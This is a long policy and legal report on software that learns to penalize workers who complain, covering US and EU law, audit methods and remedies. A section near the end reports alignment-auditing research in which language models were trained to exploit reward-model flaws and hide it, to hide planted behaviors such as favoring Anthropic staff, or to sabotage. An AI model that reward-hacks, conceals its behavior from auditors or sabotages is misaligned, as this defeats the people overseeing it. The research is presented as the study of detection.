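A worker who lost a third of their hours could almost certainly show a materially adverse action, as a retaliation claim requires. In *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), a railway moved Sheila White from driving a forklift to harder track work after she complained of harassment, and later suspended her for 37 days without pay. The Supreme Court held that an action is materially adverse if it "well might have dissuaded a reasonable worker" from making or supporting a charge. It added that a schedule change might matter little to many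 workers but enormously to a young mother with school-age children. The test is objective, so White did not have to show that anyone had been afraid to complain. A lower rank that did not reduce a worker's shifts might not meet the test.

Causation is harder to prove. In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), a doctor said that a university official had blocked a hospital from hiring him because he had accused a supervisor of bias. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that retaliation claims require but-for causation, meaning that the employer would not have taken the action if the worker had not complained. A worker claiming race or sex discrimination under Title VII can establish a violation by showing that prejudice was one motive among several, but that isn't enough in a retaliation claim.

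### Can a proxy be a but-for cause?

The but-for test may work well for penalties imposed through a proxy, even though it sounds strict. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court said that the test changes one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes, and that an event can have several but-for causes. If the worker had not complained, she would not have kept checking her earnings, and the software would not have lowered her rank. On this argument, the complaint caused the lost hours even though it was never in the data.

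The argument depends on why complainants open the page. In the hypothetical firm, 70 of the 100 complainants opened it often, compared with 10% of everyone else. If complaining leads people to open it, about 10 of these 70 would have opened it often anyway, and the other 60 did so because they complained. Each of the 70 could then argue that there was an 86% chance (60 in 70) that she lost hours because she complained, which meets the civil standard of "more likely than not". But people who already watch their pay closely may notice more to complain about. In that case the software would have marked down all 70 even if they had never complained, and none of them could prove causation. The app's logs, which the company holds, would show whether each worker started opening the page often before or after she complained.

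Employers can reasonably object that but-for causation alone is too broad a test. Suppose a worker misses a shift to testify against her employer and loses a point under an attendance rule. She would not have lost the point if she had never complained, but that doesn't make the rule retaliatory. The statute also requires the employer to "discriminate," which US courts generally take to mean treating someone differently on purpose. They therefore usually require proof that whoever made the decision knew of the complaint.

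In *Raytheon v. Hernandez* (2003), a disability case, a company refused to rehire a man who had left after failing a drug test, under a policy of not taking back anyone who had left over misconduct. The Supreme Court treated the policy as a legitimate reason, and said that if the employee who rejected him didn't know of his addiction, she could not have based the decision on it. Software that has data only on page visits seems similar to that employee, because it has no information about the complaint itself.

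A worker could try to supply the missing knowledge in at least three ways:

- **The company put complaints into the data.** If a count of contacts with human resources is an input, somebody chose to base rankings on it. This is the worker's best case.
- **Someone told the company about the effect and it kept the ranking.** This helps, but in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about sex discrimination, the Supreme Court held that intent means acting because of a harmful effect, not merely in spite of it.
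- **The model learned from managers who did know.** *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), decided under a law protecting military reservists, made an employer liable for a dismissal by an unbiased official who had relied on a hostile supervisor. But the supervisor had to have intended such a result. A manager who fired a complainant in 2021 did not intend to cut a stranger's shifts in 2026.

The Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that workers need not prove a retaliatory motive under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report certain kinds of corporate fraud. The case concerned a financial analyst who lost his job after reporting pressure to skew his research. He had to prove only that his report contributed to the dismissal. The bank then needed clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. The Court said it would not matter if an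 employer acted because it believed the employee would be happier elsewhere. A claim under the Act therefore would not fail because software had no retaliatory motive, but it still normally requires the employer to have known or suspected that the worker made a report.

US labor law also sometimes does not require proof of motive. In *NLRB v. Great Dane Trailers* (1967), a company paid vacation benefits to people who worked through a strike but not to strikers. The Supreme Court held that some conduct does so much damage to workers' rights that nobody has to prove hostility to the union. Even where the damage is slight, the employer must first offer a legitimate reason, because it has the best access to evidence of its motives. This test would apply to a ranking that took shifts away from strikers, if the strikers were employees.

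A Title VII complainant can't rely on statistics alone. The law's ban on disparate impact, the US term for indirect discrimination, covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin, but not having complained. The unions that sued Deliveroo in Bologna won on a theory of indirect discrimination, so the same evidence could succeed in Italy and fail in the United States.

The defense based on knowledge therefore probably defeats a claim over a pure proxy that nobody at the company had noticed, but it is much weaker when complaints are among the inputs. In the example, 90 of the 160 frequent openers have no retaliation claim under any of these theories because they never complained.

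### Credit law and good-faith disputes

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars creditors from discriminating against an applicant because of race, sex, age and similar characteristics, or because she has in good faith exercised a right under the Consumer Credit Protection Act. That act includes the federal laws on billing errors, credit reports and debt collection. Someone who honestly disputes a charge on her card statement is protected even if the charge turns out to be correct. She can bring her own suit against the creditor, and punitive damages can reach $10,000 in an individual case.

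A lender would find it hard to defend a model that gave past billing disputes a negative weight. If the model used calls to customer service instead, the borrower would face the same argument about causes and knowledge as the warehouse worker. Her advantage over the worker is that a creditor that refuses an application has to state its specific reasons, on request if not automatically. A letter citing "frequent contact with customer service" would at least show her which proxy the model used.

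Until July 2026, federal rules also offered a way to challenge a practice without proving intent. Regulation B, which implements the act, referred to an "effects test" under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because of its results. NCLC, a US consumer-law organization, dates that provision to 1977. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed a new version of the regulation that November and published the final rule on 22 April 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the final rule, which took effect on 21 July, removes every reference to the effects test and narrows the ban on discouraging applicants.

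According to KPMG (2026), the CFPB concluded from the act's wording that discrimination "on the basis of" a trait does not refer to the effects of an action. The act's protection for people who have exercised their rights uses the word "because," which gives them no better textual argument. NCLC responds that Congress, the courts and the CFPB's own earlier leadership had all accepted the effects test.

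Greenberg Traurig calls it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* predicts lawsuits from state attorneys general or consumer groups that could take years, and adds that California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep their own strict rules. The change leaves the ban on deliberate discrimination in place, so a lender that knowingly used customer-service calls to find people who dispute bills would still be breaking the law. It mainly weakens claims about proxies that nobody chose, and learned retaliation would produce claims of that kind.

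### California's ban on predicting who will use their rights

A California law signed on 30 September 2026 forbids employers from using an automated decision system to "predict and take adverse action against a worker for exercising their legal rights" (enacted text in GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 July 2027.

The "and" in the final wording matters because an employer whose software predicts cost, and ends up ranking complainants lower, can argue that it never predicted who would exercise a right. The March 2026 version would have banned using software to identify, profile, predict *or* take adverse action, according to a California Legislature analysis. A later legislative analysis shows that the bill still had "predict or take adverse action" in June. A separate provision bans using software to violate any employment law, but it raises the same questions as Title VII.

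Under the law, an employer that relies primarily on software to discipline or dismiss a worker must also have a person corroborate the result and then notify the worker. But the reviewer may use the same data that produced the score. If a model has lowered a complainant's score partly because of late scans, the reviewer will find those scans in her file and can honestly confirm them. Nothing requires the reviewer to check colleagues who scanned just as late and didn't complain. Losing shifts because of a lower rank may not count as discipline, in which case the employer wouldn't have to review the decision or notify the worker.

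Legislators weakened the bill in other ways before it passed. Earlier versions, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), let workers sue for damages and entitled them to a copy of 12 months of their data. Now only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it, and a worker gets a "meaningful, objective description" of her data after discipline or dismissal. Once the state shows that an employer used software for such a decision, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules on human checks. This shift in the burden of proof doesn't apply to the ban on predicting and punishing the exercise of rights.

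### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, has the wording that best fits learned retaliation. Member states must protect people who work through platforms from adverse treatment by the platform and from "any adverse consequences resulting from a complaint." Read literally, the second phrase applies whatever the motive. If a courier disputes a payment, visits the help pages more often as a result, and drops in the ranking because of those visits, the drop is a consequence of the complaint even if no manager knew about the complaint. No court appears to have tested this reading, and it depends on how each country writes the protection into its own law.

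The directive also bans platforms from processing personal data to predict whether someone will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union or taking collective action. These protections cover self-employed workers. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps.

A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can ask for an explanation of automated decisions and a review of significant ones, and the platform must answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

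A gradual loss of work may never trigger this process, because the worker can't point to a day on which anyone made a decision. In *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, Wang (2026) describes freelancers who stay on marketplaces such as Upwork for months while invitations from clients dwindle, and asks whether workers and regulators will see harmful decisions clearly enough to challenge them. Two other duties suit these cases better. Platforms must disclose the main parameters of their systems and the relative importance of each, which Glovo's couriers have had to seek in court. Platforms must also evaluate how automated decisions affect people, including on equal treatment, at least every two years and with workers' representatives involved.

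Most of this is not yet usable. All but four of the 27 member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for writing the directive into national law, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as compliant on 1 December, with about half of the other 24 debating legislation. Lithuania appears to be the fourth, judging by Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, a Hungarian report.

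Progress elsewhere varies. The Czech Republic has published a draft, and Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, expected its main provisions to apply from 1 January 2027. Germany had published no draft by 28 September, according to Eurofound (2026), although its upper house had just asked the government for a bill. CMS's *From gig to guarantee* found that Hungary had taken no steps. Stawiska adds that unions fear some countries will use implementation to weaken existing labor laws.

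The delay matters because an EU directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country has put it into national law. A courier in Milan may now be able to rely on the new protection against a platform, while a courier in Berlin can ask a court to interpret existing German law in line with the directive, or try to claim damages from the state, but can't enforce the directive directly against the company. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

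### Other workers in the EU

A warehouse employee with an ordinary contract has none of these protections. Hers come from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and from data protection law. A European Parliament briefing, EPRS (2026), describes those two as the legal framework for algorithmic management and the platform rules as an addition that covers only platform workers.

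The AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they allocate tasks based on personal behavior, monitor performance or help decide on promotion and dismissal. Developers must examine the training data for bias. Employers must tell workers before using the systems, keep logs and assign trained people to oversee them. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moves the date to 2 December 2027. Since February 2025, the Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

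The act also leaves out the many management tools that are not AI, as Stan and others have pointed out. It would cover a model fitted to past dismissals, but probably not a blind rule like Deliveroo's. This matters less for learned retaliation, because a system that has learned anything from data is likely to count as AI. But the act gives a worker no claim of her own if she loses shifts after complaining.

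The Quality Jobs Act may fill part of the gap. The plan covers five areas: algorithmic management, safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). The consultation ended on 28 September. By 30 November the Commission had not adopted a proposal, and the responsible vice-president hoped for one in early December (Aloisi and De Stefano, *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, 2026). According to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, the Commission had not confirmed whether there would be one directive or several.

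Even a quick proposal would take years to help anyone. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, five years before the deadline that most countries have now missed.

### Who must prove what

| Law | What the complainant's side must show | What the company must then show | Access to the company's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | A protected complaint, a materially adverse action and but-for cause, and usually that the decision-maker knew | A legitimate reason, which the worker can try to disprove | Through the court, if the lawsuit gets that far |
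| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Worse treatment because of a right exercised in good faith | A legitimate reason | Specific reasons for a refusal, then through the court |
| California's SB 947 | The state must show that the employer predicted and punished the use of rights | Compliance, but only with the rules on human checks | A description of the worker's own data, after discipline or dismissal |
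| Platform Work Directive | For a dismissal, facts that suggest it was for using rights under the directive | That it had other grounds | Main parameters in advance, and courts can order disclosure |

The directive shifts the burden of proof only for dismissal and its equivalents. A courier who has lost only her place in the ranking would have to rely on national law on other adverse consequences, and would need evidence that the drop came after her complaint and because of it.

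Under all four laws, the company starts with nearly all the evidence. This is a smaller problem when a manager retaliates, because the worker can often describe a threat or a sudden change of tone, and colleagues can testify. A fitted weight in an AI model leaves no such traces. A US worker who can't say why her hours fell may not be able to state a plausible claim, and without one the court will dismiss the case before she can see the company's records.

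### Strict duties or legitimate criteria

Aloisi and De Stefano propose that employers assess the risks to equality and collective rights before introducing a system and throughout its use, suspend it if it does harm, and stay responsible even if a vendor supplied the software. They would also ban monitoring of union activity. The main argument for such duties here is that the company can compare complainants with similar colleagues in its own records, while a complainant would have to sue to attempt the same comparison. They could also help the 90 people who never complained, since the company would have to change the ranking and not just compensate whoever sued.

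Employers object to the cost and complexity. BusinessEurope (2026), the main European employers' federation, argues that EU labor markets are already highly regulated and that the Commission should first make existing laws, including the Platform Work Directive, simpler to follow. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 over compliance costs and penalties. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) quotes Danielle Ochs, a lawyer for employers, as saying that "10 hoops" for each tool do not reflect reality.

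They can also argue on principle that a business may prefer workers who turn up and don't cost too much. Some complainants are unreliable, and a strict rule could shield them. The majority in *Nassar* shared this worry, describing an employee who expects to be fired and makes an unfounded accusation of discrimination so that the dismissal will look like retaliation. It also noted that retaliation charges had nearly doubled in 15 years, to more than 31,000 in 2012.

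The employers are largely right about reliability. A ranking that counts late deliveries measures something customers care about, and a complainant who is often late has no obvious right to a higher place than a colleague with the same record. Employers can make exceptions for absences that the law protects, such as those for strikes and illness. Cost is a weaker defense because it can include the cost of handling the complaint itself. If a justified complaint takes up $300 of staff time and the software subtracts that from the worker's value, the company is penalizing her for using a right. An employer could leave dispute-handling costs out of the software's objective and still rank people on punctuality and output. This would remove much of the incentive to identify complainants without protecting poor work.

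Employers may have less to lose from consulting workers than they fear. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms where consultation preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality, though three firms are a small sample.

Penalties matter too. In the earlier cost example, a higher price for dropping someone changed the cheapest choice. SB 947 sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If cutting off a likely complainant saves a company $2,000 a year, the company would still be $1,500 ahead even if it paid the penalty every time. The state can also ask a court for an injunction and punitive damages, so the deterrent will depend on how often the state discovers a violation and goes to court.

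## How an audit could detect learned retaliation

An audit for learned retaliation needs to do more than compare people who complained with people who didn't. Bad treatment causes complaints, so complainants would fare worse on average even under a system that ignored complaints.

Suppose a delivery company has 1,000 couriers. The 100 who work from a badly run depot get 20 hours a week, and the other 900 get 30. At the bad depot 40 couriers complain, and elsewhere 45 do. The 85 complainants average 25.3 hours, while everyone else averages 29.3. Nobody lost any hours for complaining, and the gap disappears if an auditor compares couriers within each depot.

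An audit can also miss retaliation that did occur. If the company restores workers' hours after they complain about having too few, and the ranking software then cuts some of those hours, the complainants may look no worse off than before. An auditor therefore has to estimate how the system would have treated the same people if they had not complained. The available methods depend on whether the auditor has the model, the company's records or neither.

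### Swapping features in the model

An auditor with access to the model can run a swap test by scoring a record, changing one feature, and scoring it again. Any difference between the two scores must come from that feature.

Lighthouse Reports ran this test on the model that Rotterdam used between 2017 and 2021 to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model had 315 inputs and combined 500 decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions. To test the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the training data, one listing everybody as a man and the other listing everybody as a woman. They scored both copies with the model and counted the records above the threshold for the riskiest 10%. The model flagged women 1.25 times as often as men.

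The results for parents show why comparing copies that differ in only one feature is better than a plain comparison. In the original data, parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7. When the journalists compared copies that differed only in parenthood, the factor for parents of one child was 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other features that parents tend to have, such as a past relationship. A plain comparison of complainants with everyone else could mislead in the same way.

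An audit that changes only one feature misses a signal spread over many. About 20 of the inputs to Rotterdam's model concerned language. Failing to meet the Dutch language requirement made a person a little over 1.5 times as likely to be above the threshold, but changing all the measures of Dutch proficiency together made them 2.22 times as likely. Several other inputs, mostly records of contact with the city, also indicated whether someone had met the requirement.

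Complaining could leave even more scattered traces. If ten habits each multiply a worker's odds of losing shifts by 1.15, changing any one of them will seem to make little difference, but together they multiply the odds by about four. The auditor has to change them as a group, and the altered records have to make sense. Lighthouse Reports found more than 130 rules linking Rotterdam's variables. For example, a parent must have at least one child. Likewise, a worker with an open dispute must have contacted somebody about it.

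The test also can't show whether a penalty is justified. Lighthouse Reports did not have the results of past investigations for the people in the data, so it could not check whether the groups with higher scores had broken the rules more often.

Access is the other obstacle. It took the journalists nearly two years to get what they needed, and of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam handed over its model. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included it in the code of a file of charts. Rotterdam's code also contained a script for checking whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

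### Searching for proxies

Often nobody knows which features identify complainants. An auditor can then train a second model to find them:

1. Get the operator's records of who contested a decision, even if the ranking doesn't use them.
2. Train a model to predict contesting from the inputs that the ranking does use, and test it on people left out of the training.
3. Group people whose performance is equal, for example in punctuality and completed orders.
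4. Within each group, check whether rank falls as the predicted chance of contesting rises.

If the prediction is no better than chance, the inputs probably can't be used to identify complainants. If it is good, the ranking could penalize them but may not, so the last step is necessary. The auditor needs the inputs, the scores and the complaint records, but not the ranking's weights.

In the hypothetical firm whose workers check their earnings page, the search would find that workers who open the page often rank below equally punctual colleagues. It would also detect the harm to the 90 frequent openers who never complained, because it sorts people by how likely they seem to complain rather than by whether they did.

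The search can fail if the measure of performance is biased. If managers give complainants poor reviews, grouping workers by those reviews will match complainants who do good work with mediocre colleagues, and the penalty will seem to disappear. Arrival times are safer than reviews, though unfair route assignments can distort them too.

An audit can also raise a false alarm. New workers may check their earnings more often and rank lower because they are inexperienced, so the auditor should compare people with similar lengths of service. If the pattern remains, the auditor can run a swap test on the features that best predict contesting to see whether they change the score.

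### Before and after a complaint

An auditor who has only logs of complaints and of how the system treated people can run an event study, which compares how people fare before and after an event with how similar people who didn't experience it fare. For complaints, the best comparison group is people who had the same grievance but didn't complain.

A payroll fault that underpays 2,000 couriers on the same day would provide both groups. Say 400 of them dispute the error and 1,600 don't:

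| Average weekly hours | Disputed the error | Did not dispute it |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks before the fault | 30.0 | 28.5 |
| Eight weeks after the fault | 27.0 | 28.0 |
| Change | −3.0 | −0.5 |

The couriers who kept quiet lost half an hour, perhaps because of the season, so the estimated effect of disputing the error is the remaining 2.5 hours.

This estimate is right only if both groups' hours would otherwise have changed by the same amount. To check, the auditor compares how their hours were changing in the weeks before the fault. If the disputers' hours were already falling faster, something other than the dispute was probably reducing them. A single week is a poor baseline because people often complain after a week with unusually few hours. Their hours would then tend to recover anyway, which could hide a penalty.

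Learned retaliation complicates this check, because a penalty based on a proxy can begin before the complaint. A courier might look at her earnings page every day for two weeks before filing a dispute. If the software marks her down for looking, her hours fall before she files, and an auditor who measures from the dispute may wrongly conclude that the dispute made no difference. Measuring from the payroll fault avoids this mistake. But some of the 1,600 who did not complain will also have checked their pay and lost hours for it, so the comparison will understate the harm.

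The auditor also has to count people who lost all their work. If 20 of the 400 disputers fell to zero hours and the auditor left them out, the average for the rest would be 28.4 hours, and the measured drop would be 1.6 hours instead of 3.

Couriers who dispute an error may also differ from those who don't. Some may be fed up and about to quit, and would work less even if they weren't penalized. Shift offers are therefore a better measure than hours worked, because the company decides who gets an offer.

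### How many people an audit needs

Small audits miss small penalties. Suppose a company normally offers a popular shift to 50% of its couriers, and an auditor wants to know whether the share falls to 45% among those who complain. With one yes-or-no outcome per person, the number needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ is 0.50 and $p_2$ is 0.45. The 1.96 sets the test at the 5% level, meaning that it would report a difference only 5% of the time if there were none. The 0.84 gives it 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per group.

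| Fall in shift offers | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| From 50% to 40% | About 380 |
| From 50% to 45% | About 1,560 |
| From 50% to 47.5% | About 6,260 |

A firm with 100 complainants and 900 other workers could reliably detect only a fall of about 14 percentage points or more. If the firm found no significant difference, a five-point penalty could easily still exist.

Recording many offers per courier helps, but each additional offer adds less information because offers to the same courier tend to be alike. If the correlation between them is 0.1, 40 offers to one courier provide about as much information as eight independent ones. The auditor would then need about 190 couriers per group.

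### Testing from outside

Outsiders without access to a company's records can run a test with their own accounts. They open pairs of accounts with the same location and order history, wait until an order goes wrong for both, and toss a coin to decide which account asks for a refund. They then compare how the company treats the two accounts afterward. Because the coin decides which account complains, earlier bad treatment can't be the reason that one complained and the other didn't.

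But the test accounts have to behave like real complainants in other ways too. A script that files a claim with one click won't open the help pages or send an angry message, so the test will miss retaliation if the company's score relies on those signals. Companies may also detect and close fake accounts. For delivery work, each account would need a real person who can pass an identity check and make the deliveries, so recruiting 1,560 pairs would be extremely expensive.

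Chatbots are much easier to test, because an auditor can simulate thousands of users. But the simulated users have to be varied to catch a model like the therapy model described earlier, which singled out 2% of its users.

Workers can also pool their own data, as shoppers for Shipt, a US grocery delivery company, did in 2020. Shipt had replaced a simple pay formula with one it didn't disclose. Willy Solis, a shopper, and Dan Calacci, a doctoral student at MIT, asked other shoppers to text screenshots of their pay to an automated tool, which compared the amounts with the old formula. More than 200 shoppers took part, and about 40% of them were earning less than they would have under the old formula.

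The Shipt audit examined pay. An audit for retaliation would also need workers to record when they disputed something, and it would need to include colleagues who had the same problem but didn't complain. People who suspect they have lost work are more likely to join, which would exaggerate any penalty, so organizers should recruit participants before the disputes begin. They would also need more people, because even with 40 shift offers each, 200 workers is only about half the number required to detect a five-point fall.

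If companies published the inputs each system uses, outsiders would know which traces to imitate or record. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* calls for companies to publish a register of all the algorithms they use to manage workers, including the source and relative importance of each input.

If privacy law prevents an operator from releasing its records, the operator can run tests that outsiders design. Lighthouse Reports designed tests of a welfare model that Amsterdam was developing, and the city ran them on real applications and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports had to trust the city, which could have sent false figures. It saw no sign that the city had done so, but the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

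### Prompting people at random to appeal

The operator can run a better experiment than any outsider. After removing posts, a social platform could show a random half of the affected users a prominent reminder that they can appeal. The reminder should lead more people to appeal without forcing anyone to.

Suppose 20% of the users who got the reminder appeal, compared with 10% of the others. Over the next six months, the platform removes another post from 30.3% of the first group and 30.0% of the second. The reminder group had 10 more appeals and 0.3 more removals per 100 users, so each extra appeal raised the chance of another removal by about 3 percentage points. The platform has to compare everyone who got the reminder with everyone who didn't, because the users who appealed weren't chosen at random.

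The calculation assumes that the reminder affects later treatment only by causing appeals. That assumption would fail if the reminder also led people to read the rules and post more carefully. A successful appeal can also clear a strike from an account, so the result combines any penalty for appealing with the benefit of winning.

The experiment also needs many people, since most of those who get the reminder would have acted the same without it. Suppose the reminder raises the share of users who appeal by 10 percentage points, and appealing lowers a user's chance of getting some benefit by five points. If half of users normally get that benefit, the two groups will differ by only half a point, and detecting that takes about 157,000 people per group. Facebook, with 44,000 complaints a day in the EU, could run this experiment, but a company with 5,000 couriers could not.

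Encouraging people to appeal would also raise an ethical problem, because appealing might harm them. The operator could reduce the risk by recording the scores people would have received after appealing, without letting any drop affect how it treats them during the experiment.

### What New York's required audits leave out

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was one of the first laws to require audits of software that makes employment decisions. It covers tools that help select people for hiring or promotion. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires an independent auditor to calculate each year how often a tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. The auditor then divides each group's rate by that of the most selected group to get its impact ratio. In the rule's example, a tool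 selects 48% of men and 47% of women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.979.

People who have complained are not one of the groups, and the law doesn't cover tools that only allocate shifts or recommend discipline. A tool could therefore pass every required audit while penalizing complainants heavily.

Adding complainants to the list would help less than it seems, because for tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argues that this misses differences elsewhere in the range. Under Deliveroo's old ranking, for example, only the top 15% of riders got the first choice of sessions. If half of the complainants scored above the median but none were in the top 15%, their impact ratio could still be a perfect 1.0.

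*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer that had posted the audit. Some auditors tested tools on made-up data, including randomly generated applicant scores.

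An audit for retaliation would have less trouble with missing data, because employers should already have records of formal complaints. Pooling data from several firms would be a bigger problem, since a severe penalty at one firm could disappear in an average across ten firms.

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers their software.

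In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the right department.

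Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, conducts such audits. They add that the city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations but refused to research why it received so few complaints, or to set up ways of finding violations without them. Relying on complaints is a particularly poor way to enforce a rule against retaliation, because people who expect a penalty for complaining are the least likely to report one.

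Enforcement of Local Law 144 may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a more aggressive commissioner, extra staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. It advises companies to list their automated employment tools. But even with better enforcement, the audits the law requires would still test for bias by race and sex, not for retaliation against people who complain.

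### Finding a behavior that nobody has described

The tests described so far are for auditors who already suspect that a system penalizes complaining. Researchers auditing language models have also tried to find bad behavior without being told what it is.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward model that scored its answers, and to conceal this. They then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three succeeded. The fourth team could only talk to the model, while the others also had its weights and training data.

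Asking such a model about itself doesn't work well. *Split Personality Training* (2026) tested a version of the same kind of model, which detected none of its own misconduct when asked to review its answers. The researchers then trained an add-on that reports on the model's answers without influencing them. The add-on detected the misconduct and identified the specific flaw the model was exploiting.

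Human teams can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so Anthropic built the AI agents described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* to do it. Sheshadri and colleagues have since tested such agents on a larger scale. They planted one of 14 hidden behaviors in each of 56 models and trained the models not to disclose it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then questioned each one and made ten guesses. It identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% with the best extra tool.

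In the planted behavior most like learned retaliation, a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation, but it did much better with a tool that makes the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated such people, and it identified the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

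If a customer-service model kept inventing customers who complain, the same tool might reveal that it had learned to treat complainants differently. But Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately planted their behaviors with narrow training, and they warn that behavior that emerges on its own may be harder to find. A model that learned to penalize complainants from millions of ordinary conversations might not leave such an obvious trace.

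Anthropic has also tested the methods it uses to audit models before release. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not wrongly flag two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, which made the task easier. But a model that penalizes complaints might go unnoticed even if it hides nothing, because each user sees only her own treatment.

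More transcripts don't always make up for a lack of access to a model's internal data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) measured how well auditors could detect lies by four language models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On average, 3,000 transcripts alone gave a score of 0.90, while 100 transcripts plus data from one of a model's internal layers gave 0.92. With a Mistral model, however, more transcripts could make up for the missing internal data. Lying is different from retaliation, but the result suggests that an auditor should ask for access to the model's internal data before asking for more logs.

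### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to withhold complaint data from the ranking, much as France's benefits fund excluded most contact data from its new risk score. This does little harm if complaints don't help predict anything the company legitimately cares about. But it makes fraud harder to detect where false claims are common, and the ranking can still use any proxy for complaints. The company shouldn't delete the records, because the proxy search and the event study both depend on them. It can store them where auditors have access but the ranking software doesn't.

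To avoid a rule like Deliveroo's, which ignored the reasons for absences, a company has to record strikes. A separate program can then remove strikes and other protected absences from workers' records before the records reach the ranking software. However, some workers may not want to report that they were on strike.

To counter proxies for complaint status, the company can include that status when it trains the model, then enter the same value for everyone when it calculates scores. The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed this method in 2011 for traits such as race.

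Suppose each of the 100 complainants in the hypothetical firm costs $300 in staff time and nobody else costs anything. A model without complaint data would predict a cost of about $131 for workers who often open the earnings page and $11 for other workers. A model with complaint data would attribute the whole $300 to complaining and nothing to opening the page. If the firm then entered the average complaint rate of 10% for every worker, each would have a predicted cost of $30, and those who often open the page would no longer rank lower. The firm has to accept these less accurate predictions if it wants to stop penalizing people for complaining. The method also requires good records. If many workers complain informally to a supervisor who writes nothing down, the model will still give some weight to opening the page.

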